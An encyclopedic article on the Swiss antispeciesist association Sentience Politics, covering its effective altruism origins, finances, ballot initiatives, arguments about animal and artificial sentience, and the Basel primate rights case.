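# Sentience Politics: the Swiss antispeciesist organisation and its ballot initiatives

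## Origins, the 2017 split and how the organisation works

Sentience Politics is a Swiss association that campaigns to reduce the suffering of animals, mainly by putting proposals to popular votes. It has its seat in Basel and usually goes by Sentience, a word that means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The association is antispeciesist, meaning it holds that similar interests deserve similar weight regardless of species. Since 2014 its campaigners have launched initiatives for more plant-based food in public canteens, for fundamental rights for primates in the canton of Basel-Stadt, and for a federal ban on factory farming. Voters rejected the primate and factory farming initiatives in 2022. In October 2025 the association and three partner organisations announced another federal initiative, which would give all farmed animals regular time outdoors.

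### Beginnings in the effective altruism movement

Sentience grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its parent organisation was the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a family of non-profits that shared the aim of reducing suffering, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry. EAF's *ANBI Information* listed a broader official purpose that included poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and the responsible handling of future technologies. Alongside Sentience, EAF ran Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising project, and the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering in the long run.

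Sources differ on whether Sentience began in 2013 or 2014. According to Sentience's *Transparency* page, it began in 2014 as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and the EAF's 2017 announcement, *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, gives the same year. The EAF's page of past projects, however, dates the launch to 2013. The earliest public work dates from spring 2014. *Nachhaltige Ernährung* ("Sustainable Nutrition"; Vollmer, Germann and Mannino, 2014), the first position paper, appeared that April, and the first popular initiative began in Basel the same spring, according to Sentience's *Sustainable food* page. The evidence for 2014 is better, but the paper and the initiative probably took some months to prepare, so the founders may well have started work in 2013 and gone public in 2014.

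Accounts of Sentience Politics' parent organisation are also confusing. According to the EA Forum's *Sentience Politics* entry, the group started as a project of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a German secular humanist organisation. This fits with the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) account, because EAF's *ANBI Information* names GBS Switzerland, the Swiss Giordano Bruno association in Basel, as one of its two predecessors, alongside Effective Altruism Switzerland. Sentience therefore began among people who worked first under the Giordano Bruno name and then under the EAF name. The wording of its aims also suggests this link. When the German foundation and its Swiss sister launched a joint project on effective altruism, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* page described the goal as improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as possible", a phrase that is also in Sentience's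 current statutes.

In its early years, Sentience Politics described itself as an antispeciesist think tank. It wrote position papers and ran political initiatives. It also wanted to encourage effective giving within the animal rights movement, which it considered short of money.

Adriano Mannino, a philosopher and co-founder of EAF, supplied much of the early political reasoning. The German weekly Jungle World reported, somewhat sarcastically, on a summer festival talk in which he said that people overrate their own consumer choices. He argued that spreading veganism through shopping would require persuading every consumer, whereas in a democracy 51 percent of the vote is enough to pass a law for everybody. This argument explains why a group of effective altruists turned to ballots. It offers less guidance on how to win a majority, and none of Sentience's initiatives on primates or farm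 animals has so far come close to one.

In one year before the split, donors earmarked CHF 134,687 for Sentience, according to the accounts of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). This was over a third of all restricted donations to EAF and slightly more than Raising for Effective Giving attracted.

### The 2017 split

By 2017 Sentience was combining research, movement-building and political initiatives. After a strategic review, EAF concluded that political campaigning and research on animal advocacy would both do better in separate organisations.

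The political work continued under the name Sentience Politics, which became an independent association under Swiss law. EAF said at the time that the association would focus exclusively on political initiatives, with the federal initiative against factory farming as its priority. EAF had wanted a national initiative since it launched the project. After the separation, two EAF people, Jonas Vollmer and Tobias Pulver, stayed on the Sentience board, and EAF continued to provide operational support.

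Research on advocacy moved to a new organisation, the Sentience Institute, led by two former Sentience Politics staff members, Kelly Witwicki as executive director and Jacy Reese as research director. The institute set out to study how people come to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. EAF gave it a seed grant of $60,000, which according to its launch post would cover its start-up costs and all its expenses through December. The Centre for Effective Altruism received donations for the institute while it waited for American charitable status.

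A third part of the old organisation, a research project on wild animal suffering, stayed with EAF, where Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander continued the work. In 2019 the project merged with Utility Farm to form Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports research on wild animal welfare.

Sentience Politics still operates, but EAF, its former parent organisation, has since wound down. In 2020 EAF stopped using its own brand and renamed the Foundational Research Institute the Center on Long-Term Risk, which carries on a similar mission. The Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to its legal notice, and its German association is no longer active either.

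The division of labour from 2017 has only partly held. Article 2 of Sentience's statutes still lists scientific research among its activities, and its staff still write reports, though now for particular campaigns. Since 2022 Sentience has also pressured supermarkets. In 2025 it measured four Swiss retailers against a European welfare standard for broiler chickens and asked consumers to write to the retailers.

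### Leadership and Meret Schneider's career

*Grundrechte für Primaten* ("Fundamental Rights for Primates"; Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016) made the case for the Basel primate initiative in April 2016. Mannino, then president of Sentience Politics, was a co-author. He was also president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and eventually resigned from that post and from the board. In its farewell notice, EAF called him the main creative mind behind many of its activities and mentioned strategic differences among the reasons for his departure.

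Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass took over as co-directors when the organisation became independent in 2017. Silvano Lieger also served as executive director and worked on a national and a cantonal ballot initiative, according to collaboratio helvetica's *Silvano Lieger* profile. Philipp Ryf, the longest-serving figure, was with the group from its founding until 2025, first as co-president, then as co-leader of the factory farming campaign and finally as managing director. He now heads the political work of Swiss Animal Protection and sits on Sentience's advisory board, according to Sentience's *Philipp Ryf* page. Naomi Rey and Bettina Huber, who had each previously run an area of the organisation, have been co-directors since 1 October 2025.

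Schneider went furthest in politics. According to Moneycab, a business site that carried her columns, she is a Green from Uster in the canton of Zurich, was born in 1992, and sat in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, from 2019 to 2023. She became co-director in 2017 and had left the post by the 2023 election. Her candidate profile in smartvote's *National Council elections 2023* lists her occupation as politics and consulting for Four Paws, an animal welfare organisation that later joined Sentience in the outdoor access initiative.

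She lost her seat in that election. In August 2024 her party colleague Bastien Girod announced his resignation, and The Swiss Times named Schneider as his successor in *Green Bastien Girod resigns from the National Council* (2024). She returned for the winter session that opened in December 2024. Ziegler (2024) reported in *Green Meret Schneider back in the National Council* that her first proposal was a nationwide duty to register and castrate outdoor cats, because shelters were full and people were drowning or abandoning kittens. The National Council has since turned down a motion for compulsory castration. The animal protection group NetAP attacked that decision, according to Aebi in *Kastrationspflicht für Streunerkatzen* ("Compulsory Castration for Stray Cats").

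Her opponents think better of her than that record might suggest. Ziegler quoted two farmers from the Swiss People's Party, a right-wing party that often voted against her. One praised her knowledge of her subject and the other found her easy to work with. On 28 November 2026 the members of her local party, Grüne Bezirk Uster, unanimously proposed her for a top place on the Green list for another term. The party's press release, *Meret Schneider für Spitzenplatz auf der Nationalratsliste vorgeschlagen* (2026), credits her with repeated improvements in animal protection despite a centre-right majority, though this is the party's view of its own candidate. Next term she wants to work on AI policy as well as on animals and farming.

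### Money and the choice of campaigns

Sentience is small for an organisation that runs national campaigns. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its income that year was CHF 424,477, a third more than in 2024. About half came from donations (CHF 209,743) and about a quarter from foundations and other institutions (CHF 111,225). Members paid CHF 42,285 in fees, and another CHF 48,065 was raised specifically for the outdoor access initiative. Salaries were by far the largest expense, at CHF 268,414. Sentience ended the year with a surplus of CHF 9,592, after a loss of CHF 93,234 in 2024, and had only CHF 93,954 in equity. It planned to raise more than twice that amount, CHF 200,000, from the public for the start of the outdoor access signature drive alone.

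Effective altruists have continued to fund some of Sentience's work. EA Funds, which makes grants from donations pooled by people in the movement, had given Sentience more than $120,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. In a later appeal on the funding platform Manifund, Sentience listed its funders as EA Funds, one anonymous European foundation and several anonymous Swiss ones. The institutions that Sentience thanked by name for 2025 were three Swiss foundations, the classified advertising site Craigslist and the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that campaigns for chickens. EA Funds was not among them. The movement's share of the budget therefore seems to have shrunk, though the anonymous donors make it hard to be sure.

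Its methods still come from effective altruism. In choosing a campaign Sentience applies three tests, which charities and donors in the movement commonly use to compare causes:

- **Scope:** how much would solving the problem reduce animal suffering?
- **Tractability:** how much progress would additional resources bring?
- **Neglectedness:** how many resources are others already putting in?

For example, Sentience named food as a priority for 2026 on roughly these grounds. It judged that the suffering of farmed animals is immense (scope), that changing what people eat can achieve a lot for relatively little effort (tractability), and that discussions of sustainability seldom take diet seriously (neglectedness). The judgement about tractability is the most open to dispute, since it depends on what voters, city councils and canteen managers will accept, and Sentience can only really find that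 out by campaigning.

### How Swiss initiatives work

A popular initiative is a proposal that citizens put to a binding vote by collecting a set number of signatures. Switzerland has initiatives at the federal level, in its 26 cantons and in its municipalities.

At the federal level, citizens can use an initiative only to change the constitution, not to propose an ordinary law, so campaigners who want new rules on farm animals have to propose them as constitutional amendments. A committee of between 7 and 27 citizens registers the text and then has 18 months to collect 100,000 valid signatures, a little under 2 percent of the electorate. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, then gives its opinion. Parliament checks that the proposal is valid and recommends a yes or a no. The factory farming initiative came to a vote three years after campaigners submitted its signatures in September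 2019.

Cantons and municipalities set their own signature thresholds. Basel-Stadt requires 3,000 signatures within 18 months, and the city of Zurich requires 3,000 within six. A simple majority of those voting decides the outcome at both levels. Cantonal initiatives can change a canton's laws as well as its constitution, but must respect federal law. Municipal initiatives can affect only what the municipality controls, such as the food in its own canteens. Sentience began at these lower levels, an obvious starting point for a young organisation with little money.

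Federal initiatives come in two forms. Most, including the factory farming initiative, contain a drafted text whose exact words enter the constitution if it passes. The outdoor access initiative is a general proposal, which states an aim and leaves the drafting to Parliament. Tierwelt's *Mehr Auslauf für Nutztiere* (2026) ("More Outdoor Access for Farm Animals") points out that campaigners have hardly ever used this form. If Parliament agrees with the aim, it writes an amendment and puts it to the vote. If Parliament disagrees, the people first vote on whether it must write one, and a yes leads to a second vote on the finished amendment. A general proposal gives opponents fewer details to attack, but the campaigners lose control of the wording, and a reluctant Parliament might do little with it.

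The authorities can also answer an initiative with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional text on the same ballot. Voters may approve both, and a tie-break question decides which one takes effect if both pass. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law that meets some of the initiative's demands without changing the constitution. If the committee finds the offer good enough, it can withdraw the initiative before the vote. This option gives the committee much of its bargaining power, both in and outside Parliament. According to Tierwelt, the backers of the outdoor access initiative postponed the start of signature collection from spring to summer 2026 to allow talks with the Swiss Farmers' Union, and offered to withdraw the initiative if a deal brought clearly more outdoor access.

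Any amendment to the federal constitution needs a double majority, meaning a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons. The popular result in each canton decides how that canton's vote counts. Twenty cantons have a full vote and six, including Basel-Stadt, have half a vote, which makes 23 in all, so an amendment needs at least 12. Uri has the same full vote as Zurich, which has about forty times as many people. A proposal that does well in the big cities can therefore win the popular vote and still fail. Most initiatives do not win even the popular vote, and Swiss voters have accepted only about one federal initiative in ten since 1891.

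## Whose interests count: sentience, antispeciesism and artificial minds

Sentience's ballot initiatives rest on a moral argument that the organisation set out in essays on its early website. The most important essay, from about 2016, survives as the Effective Altruism Foundation's *The Case against Speciesism*. It starts with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer took up the idea in *Animal Liberation* and popularised the word speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

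### The argument against speciesism

The argument has four premises:

1. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers.
2. Similar interests deserve similar weight.
3. Species membership is no reason to discount an interest.
4. Many animals are sentient.

If all four are true, a pig's suffering counts as much as equally intense suffering in a human, and factory farming is very hard to defend.

To support the claim about suffering, Sentience Politics asked readers to remember a time of intense pain and consider whether the pain was bad because they could speak or do calculus. The usual objection, that animals cannot have rights because they cannot have duties, would also deny rights to young children and some people with severe mental disabilities, who do have human rights. Any intelligence threshold would exclude some human who fell a point below it, and a far more intelligent machine could use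 the same reasoning to justify enslaving humanity.

Sentience Politics dealt more briefly with the view that ethics is only a set of rules that serve human self-interest. It replied that this view would also excuse slavery, as long as the slaveholders were secure. The reply works against a morality that the powerful write for themselves, but less well against philosophers who base morality on terms that everyone bound by them could accept, because animals are not bound by any terms. Those philosophers still have to explain what people owe to humans who will never be able to agree to any terms.

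Giving similar interests similar weight does not mean treating everyone alike. A carrot has no interests, because its life cannot go well or badly for it. A pig has an interest in avoiding pain and in having company and things to do. Humans share those interests and have others, such as freedom of religion and expression. Denying a pig freedom of expression is therefore not speciesist, although it would be wrong to silence a pig that could express opinions.

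Many people object to antispeciesism because they feel more for other humans. Sentience Politics answered that people also feel more for their own ethnic group, but should not conclude that other groups matter less. This shows that empathy is a poor measure of how much someone's suffering matters, but not that people must be impartial in everything they do. Most parents would save their own child first without believing that other children are worth less.

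The claim about species has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. One objection is that humans deserve special status because they typically reason and make moral choices, even if some individuals cannot. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) replies that belonging to a group does not give a member the qualities typical of that group. If most Sherlock Holmes stories have gripping plots and one does not, the dull one is not a good story just because the others are.

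Another objection concerns the comparison with racism. *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice*, from the Prindle Institute, argues that racists typically reason from a trait such as skin colour, and that the rationale for favouring humans differs in key respects. The objection has some force, because humans and chickens do differ in ability. An antispeciesist can accept this and still ask whether a particular difference is relevant to the interest at stake. A chicken's inability to do mathematics is a good reason not to give it schooling, but has no bearing on how much a broken leg hurts.

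Whether many animals are sentient is a question of evidence. Descartes argued in the 17th century that animals have no inner experience, and few people now agree with him about mammals. For other animals, the answer depends on what sentience is and how anyone could detect it.

The essay left out killing because whether death harms an animal is a complex question. Its argument alone therefore does not establish a right to life, which the Basel primate initiative also demanded.

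### What sentience is, and some hard cases

Sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, can exist without intelligence, the ability to solve problems, and vice versa. A newborn baby feels pain but can solve very few problems, while a chess program plays superbly and presumably feels nothing. Philosophers call a baby a moral patient, meaning that others should care about its well-being. According to the EA Forum's *Moral patienthood* entry, a baby is not a moral agent, because it cannot tell right from wrong.

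Personhood also differs from sentience. In law a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including a company, which has no feelings. Being alive is not enough for sentience, since a carrot is alive but not sentient. These distinctions need not decide everything about how to treat someone. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, considers the possibility that we have one set of duties to rational beings, another to sentient beings and a third to living beings.

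Hardly anyone doubts that chimpanzees can suffer, but chickens probably can too, so sentience alone gives no reason to protect chimpanzees first. A campaign for primates needs further arguments, about their mental abilities or what is politically achievable.

Sentience is harder to establish in fish. Sentience Politics' *Why Politics Must Extend Beyond Our Own Species* calls the evidence "clear and unequivocal" for animals from pigs to fish. That is too strong for fish, since some scientists still dispute that they feel pain. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which researches and recommends animal charities, was more careful. Its staff disagreed about many of the philosophical questions but agreed that there are good reasons to think commonly farmed animals, including fish, are sentient. The answer matters a lot because ACE estimates that farmed fish account for about 43 percent of all the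 days that animals spend on farms.

With insects the evidence is thinner. ACE listed several possible signs of sentience in bees and other insects:

- They learn from reward and punishment.
- They behave as if stressed or anxious.
- They become pessimistic when agitated.
- They respond to painkillers.
- They have a centralised nervous system.

ACE added that there is little agreement on which criteria to use. Later reviews have strengthened the case for sentience. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* reports that these reviews put the probability of sentience in many orders of small animals higher than people commonly believe. The London School of Economics is preparing a report on insect sentience, according to its *Invertebrate Sentience*.

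A computer program is the hardest case. The definition does not require flesh or nerves, so it does not rule programs out, but the signs that researchers look for in animals are hard to apply to them. Ordinary software often learns from reward and punishment, so either a great many programs are slightly sentient or such learning is weak evidence of sentience outside biology. Painkillers have no equivalent in a program. A chatbot can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels anything, because it has learned from human writing.

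### The 2016 research on animal sentience

In autumn 2016 ACE learned that Sentience Politics was planning to systematically investigate and catalogue the evidence on animal sentience, a project much like ACE's own. ACE paused its project, reasoning that Sentience Politics would probably put in more work and that one good study was nearly as useful as two. It gave Sentience Politics the resources it had collected and its views on the philosophical questions.

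ACE wanted a catalogue of neuroscientific and behavioural studies, sorted by feature (such as play or response to painkillers) and by kind of animal. No such catalogue seemed to exist, and ACE expected Sentience Politics to produce one within a year or so. The 2017 split came within that time, and the new Sentience Institute mainly studied people's attitudes to other beings rather than which beings can feel.

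ACE's post also shows that the evidence was far from settling practical questions. ACE conceded in a footnote that its definition of sentience was "not specific enough for rigorous analysis". People also disagree about whether sentience is all or nothing or comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, a tenfold difference in sentience between chickens and fish, for example, could decide which a charity should help first.

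### Animals in the wild

Sentience Politics concluded that suffering in nature deserves the same concern as suffering on farms, because a starving deer suffers whether or not a human is responsible. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering*, a shorter version of its essay on the subject, it argued that anyone starving or being eaten alive would want help, and that wild animals should get help for the same reason.

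The longer version, which the Center for Reducing Suffering republished, also estimates that for every human there are at least 10 farmed animals, probably 1,000 to 100,000 wild vertebrates, and plausibly 100 million to a billion "bugs", including insects, spiders and earthworms. By these estimates, bugs suffer more in total than farmed animals even if each one suffers only a ten-millionth as much. Sentience Politics also observed that the animal movement paid almost no attention to wild animal suffering. It therefore made research on the subject one of its top priorities.

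It accepted that people understand ecosystems too poorly for immediate large-scale intervention, and proposed a research field called welfare biology, followed by small trials. People already vaccinate some wild animals, give others contraceptives and build wildlife crossings. The shorter version adds that a large-scale intervention might follow a long period of trials. EAF's Foundational Research Institute was starting a research programme in welfare biology in 2016, according to Sentience Politics' *Speakers* page for its conference that year.

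Sentience Politics answered two objections to helping wild animals. The first was that people should leave nature alone. The organisation replied that people already change the lives of wild animals through cities, farming, pollution and climate change. The second was that past interventions have gone badly. It replied that people intervened for selfish reasons or for conservation, so there is hardly any record of attempts to improve the welfare of individual animals.

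The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because good motives do not make an ecosystem easier to predict. If people vaccinate rabbits, for instance, more rabbits may survive the disease and then starve in winter.

Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, grant that a duty to reduce the suffering of all sentient creatures would, other things being equal, extend to the wild, but they regard the problem as intractable. Sentience Politics said that tractability was very uncertain and looked low at first glance. Both therefore doubt that much can be done now, but they disagree about whether research could change that. Sentience Politics' warning about the "certain catastrophe of inaction" does not settle the matter, since an intervention that goes wrong can make a catastrophe worse.

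### What Sentience Politics wrote about artificial sentience

Sentience Politics wrote explicitly about artificial sentience, meaning sentience in a machine or program, whether or not any exists today. It did so in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Importance of the Far Future*, another essay from the early website. The essay probably dates from 2016 or 2017, because it mentions as news a SpaceX plan to colonise Mars as early as 2024. A 2020 reissue names the author as Tobias Baumann, who was director of strategy at Sentience Politics in 2016 and also coordinated its research.

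Baumann warned that progress in AI could eventually lead to "sentient digital minds". People might create vast numbers of them and struggle to empathise with them. The result could resemble the exploitation of animals on a much larger scale. He suggested that AI companies agree in advance on what to do if a system appeared to be sentient, and he wanted advocates to spread concern for digital sentience before it emerged. In his view, concern for suffering should not depend on factors such as species, sex, location or substrate (the material a mind runs on).

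The essay also describes a second danger, that AI could cause suffering. A system more intelligent than humans but with the wrong values could harm humans and animals in pursuit of its goals. It might even create "suffering subroutines", parts of its own software that suffer, to help achieve them.

Artificial minds featured little in Sentience Politics' public events. Its May 2016 conference had talks on wild animals, farm animals, law and the psychology of speciesism, but no talk title mentioned AI or digital minds. Baumann came closest with *The Moral Significance of Future Technologies*, warning in the abstract that new technologies could cause unprecedented suffering, but without naming AI.

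The main aim in the organisation's statutes is to improve the lives of "as many sentient beings as possible", which could include sentient machines, although the same article also commits the association to animal welfare and antispeciesism. Sentience describes its own work more narrowly, writing that since 2014 it has sought to reduce the suffering of non-human animals in Switzerland.

Its campaigns fit the narrower description. The ballot initiatives have concerned primates, farm animals and food. A recent campaign for "invisible animals" (pigeons, rats, bees and fish) collected 34,970 signatures. Bees are the furthest Sentience has gone from the animals people usually care about, and it has launched no initiative for machines. This choice is understandable for an organisation that needs to win majority votes.

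### The Sentience Institute and public opinion

The Sentience Institute took the idea much further. Its research centres on the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests a society takes into account. The historian William Lecky introduced the concept in 1869 and Singer popularised it in 1981. In *Our Perspective*, last updated in June 2023, the institute imagines a society with all sentient beings in the innermost circle. Such a society would give full consideration to each being's interests but would not necessarily treat all beings the same.

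The institute regards substrate, species and location in space or time as morally irrelevant in themselves. It used to focus on farmed animals, but by 2023 most of its work concerned digital minds. It gives two main reasons. Digital minds may be easy to create and copy, so there could be extremely many. Many would also be so unlike humans that people might exclude them from moral consideration, as they now exclude most animals.

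Harris (2021), in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience*, added that early work could substantially influence research and regulation because academics, policymakers and activists were becoming more interested in the moral consideration of artificial beings. Baumann was among the essay's reviewers, which links it directly to the earlier work at Sentience Politics. The argument's weak point is that nobody knows what sentient machines would be like or what they would need, so researchers could work for years on protections that turn out to be useless.

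The institute runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to track what Americans think about AI, particularly sentient AI. It repeats the questions over time with nationally representative samples. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the data. They surveyed 1,232 people in November and December 2021, and two more waves in 2023 brought the total to 3,500.

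In the first wave of the Sentience Institute's survey, 74.91 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.25 percent agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. In 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, while 38 percent supported legal rights for it. People can agree that something deserves respect without committing themselves to much, so the figure for rights is probably a better guide to what they would accept in practice.

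ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 and 2023 waves, so the researchers could see whether it had changed opinions. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and the main 2023 wave. Overall, people attributed more mind to AI in 2023 and showed more moral concern for it, but also felt more threatened by it. The Sentience Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025. It has also been studying "substratism", a counterpart to speciesism based on what a mind is made of.

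All the questions about respect and rights assume the AI is sentient, so the answers do not show how people would behave in the more likely case that experts disagreed about whether a particular system could feel anything.

### Could insects or machines outweigh humans?

Numbers matter more as moral concern extends to more kinds of beings. If there are 100 million bugs for every person, then bugs as a group outweigh humanity once each bug counts for more than a hundred-millionth of a person. Many people take this as proof that the argument is flawed. Artificial minds raise the same problem more acutely, because a company with enough computers could keep copying them.

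ACE's calculations show how unstable such comparisons are. If a bug has a millionth of the moral value of a farmed animal, all the bugs in the world matter 42 to 416 times as much as all the chickens, turkeys, cows and pigs on farms. If it has a billionth, the farmed animals matter 2.4 to 24 times as much as the bugs. These results assume about 24 billion farmed animals. With the 33 billion in ACE's footnote, the first range would be 30 to 303. Nobody can measure the value of a bug to within a factor of a thousand, so the calculation cannot determine which group should come first.

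The Sentience Institute has recognised the problem in its research agenda, *Prioritization Questions for Artificial Sentience*, which asks whether the moral circle could expand too far and lead people to use resources badly. Sentience Politics accepted the numbers more readily and used them as a reason to study wild animals.

Sentience Politics argued that even if flies suffer, reducing their suffering may not be the best use of limited resources at present. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a more modest precautionary principle, under which doubt about animals' sentience is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection when they face serious harm. An insect farm could follow this principle by killing the insects quickly, without anyone having to work out how much a million insects matter. For AI, another option is not to create vast numbers of possibly sentient systems.

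Sebo also considers separate duties to people we have particular relationships with. These would let humans prioritise their families and fellow citizens while still avoiding harm to insects. It is difficult to say how much priority is fair without bringing back the favouritism that antispeciesists reject.

The objection is strongest against theories that add up well-being across all beings, and the Sentience Institute describes its approach as broadly utilitarian. Fundamental rights protect each individual, even when a larger group would gain from a violation. But someone still has to decide who holds them. Raffael Fasel, lead author of the Basel primate paper, has since proposed assigning fundamental rights by species membership, so that all humans keep equal rights and other species can gain them. Cochrane's *In defence of sentient rights* (2026) welcomes the attempt to protect human equality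 but argues that rights should depend on sentience. Fasel's approach would let advocates begin with a few species, while Cochrane's would extend rights to every animal that can suffer.

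## Fundamental rights for primates: the Basel initiative

In June 2016 Sentience Politics launched a cantonal initiative to give non-human primates two fundamental rights. Non-human primates include great apes, monkeys, lemurs and lorises, and estimates of the number of species range from 300 to 500. The initiative would have added one line to the list of fundamental rights in paragraph 11 of the Basel-Stadt constitution. In the English wording on Sentience Politics' *Political level* page, the canton would guarantee "the right of non-human primates to life and to bodily and mental integrity".

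The campaigners chose Basel because the canton had international drug companies, Switzerland's oldest zoo and fairly progressive voters, Fasel, Blattner and colleagues explained on the website of the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that goes to court for animals. About 300 primates lived there at the time. In the position paper, Fasel and colleagues counted almost 180 in research in 2014, which was 71 percent of all primates in Swiss research, and about 130 in the zoo.

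### How a fundamental right differs from animal protection law

Swiss animal protection law works by weighing interests. The federal Animal Welfare Act recognises that animals have dignity, but a person who harms an animal violates its dignity only if no overriding interest justifies the harm. For experiments, the authorities compare the animal's suffering with the knowledge researchers expect to gain. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court ruled against experiments on rhesus monkeys in Zurich because they were very unlikely to produce useful knowledge. The judges still held that a large enough gain could justify harming even a primate's most vital interests.

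A fundamental right can also be weighed against other interests, within limits. The state may restrict the right if a law permits it, a public interest or someone else's fundamental right justifies it, and the restriction is proportionate. The state may never infringe the core of the right, however much others would gain. Fasel and colleagues write that under a right to life, a keeper could kill an ape to save a child it was attacking, if nothing else would work. Killing an ape for an experiment, or because the zoo had run out of enclosures, would violate the right.

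Fundamental rights also oblige the state to act. Unlike a ban on killing, a right to life requires the authorities to protect someone whose life is in danger. Rights change the holder's status too, because the law can protect even objects through prohibitions, but only a rights holder has interests that count equally with the same interests of other holders. This recognition was a large part of why the campaigners wanted rights for primates.

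### The argument of the position paper

Fasel and colleagues start from the principle that equal interests deserve equal protection, regardless of species. They then try to show that primates share the interests that the two rights protect in humans.

The right to bodily integrity is based on primates' interest in avoiding pain. Primates have a central nervous system and opioid receptors, protect injured parts of their bodies, and react less to pain after taking painkillers. For mental integrity, the paper cites research on primates that became depressed after separation, neglect or abuse. It also describes a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys went without food rather than give another monkey an electric shock.

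The right to life needs a separate argument, because a painless death causes no suffering. Fasel and colleagues argue that primates remember the past and anticipate the future, so even a painless death interrupts a life that extends over time. They cite Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo who collected and hid stones to throw at visitors later. Death also deprives a primate of good experiences it would otherwise have had.

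They add that pain exists to keep animals alive, so denying that a creature capable of pain has an interest in living is like denying that one with eyes has an interest in seeing. But even if pain evolved because it helped animals survive, that does not show that a particular animal has a stake in its own future. The argument about lost good experiences is stronger, though it applies to chickens as much as to chimpanzees.

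Fasel and colleagues then consider the traits usually cited to justify reserving these rights for humans, including language, reason, culture and self-awareness. As in the general case against speciesism, requiring an advanced ability such as complex language would exclude some humans, while simpler abilities such as tool use also occur in other primates. Even a uniquely human ability would at most support a right that protects that ability.

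Finally, they argue that existing law is not enough. It allows other interests to outweigh even a primate's core interests, and in their view commissions often accept a researcher's word that new therapies might follow. They describe an experiment at the University of Fribourg in which researchers implanted probes in the brains of two macaques, cut their spinal cords to paralyse a hand, and had them pick food out of hollows for months. The researchers then killed both animals and two others. A doctors' group for animal protection later gave the experiment the lowest possible score for usefulness.

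This step is the easiest to dispute. If commissions weigh interests badly, better commissions or a ban on painful experiments might be enough. The paper quotes two federal commissions on ethics and animal experiments in support, but there they only ask whether great apes, and possibly all primates, need special rules. In 2006 the same commissions recommended banning stressful experiments on great apes, but a majority considered such experiments acceptable on other primates.

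### Objections and replies

Fasel and colleagues reject the objection that rights require duties. Like the essay on speciesism, they point out that small children have rights but no duties. Others enforce those rights for them. The canton already had an authority that protects children and vulnerable adults, and it could similarly appoint an ombudsperson or a guardian for a few hundred primates.

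They also deny wanting human rights for monkeys, since the initiative did not ask for freedom of expression or religion. It did not ask for a right to liberty either, so the zoo could keep its primates as long as it did not kill them arbitrarily and took steps to prevent physical and mental harm.

The paper's reply about medical research is less reassuring. It denies that the rights would make such research impossible, but its only example of research that could continue is work at severity grade 0, which causes the animals no strain. *Primatismus* (Renninger and Buch, 2018), a critique published by the University of Zurich's institute of laboratory animal science, reported that researchers used 198 primates in Swiss experiments in 2016. Of these, 108 were in grade 0 experiments, in which the scientists mostly just watched the animals. If applied strictly across Switzerland, the rights would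 therefore have threatened the experiments on the other 90.

### From the launch to the Federal Supreme Court

The canton published the initiative on 22 June 2016. The campaigners collected 3,080 valid signatures, 80 more than they needed, and the cantonal chancellery confirmed the total in September 2017. On 10 January 2018 the Grand Council, the cantonal parliament, followed the government's advice and declared the initiative invalid because it conflicted with federal law.

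According to *AppGer BS VG.2018.1* (Glaser and Lehner, 2019), the government reasoned that the Swiss Civil Code treats animals as a special category of legal objects, and that objects cannot hold rights. It also reasoned that a canton could not turn primates into legal persons because only the federal government can change civil law.

Three voters appealed, and on 15 January 2019 the canton's constitutional court ruled in their favour. The judges held that civil law governs relations between private parties and does not stop a canton from creating rights against itself. Glaser and Lehner agreed, arguing that if the Civil Code had the effect the government claimed, no canton could let people vote at 16, because the Code sets adulthood at 18. Federal animal protection law was a bigger obstacle. The court found that it fully regulates how private parties treat primates, so the canton could impose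 stricter rules only on its own institutions.

Six members of the Grand Council, acting as private citizens, took the case to the Federal Supreme Court. It dismissed their appeal on 16 September 2020 in judgment 1C_105/2019. Bundesgericht's *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020), the court's press release, gives the main reasons:

- If an initiative can reasonably have a lawful meaning, the people should vote on it.
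- Cantons may go beyond the protection in the federal constitution.
- The initiative would create special rights for primates and leave the distinction between animal rights and human rights intact.
- The clause would directly bind only cantonal and municipal bodies, because fundamental rights are mainly rights against the state.

The second point was familiar in Swiss law, and Basel-Stadt had recently used this freedom. In June 2018 its voters adopted a right to housing, which is now in paragraph 11, section 2, letter c of the cantonal constitution, where the primate clause would have gone.

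The appellants mainly complained that people had signed for a much broader measure than the one proposed. The explanation on the signature sheets mentioned several hundred primates in the canton that needed protection, but not that the clause would bind mainly public bodies. The judges called the explanation partly "questionable and misleading", but let the initiative stand because it did aim to bind the canton too and the authorities could correct the false impression before the vote.

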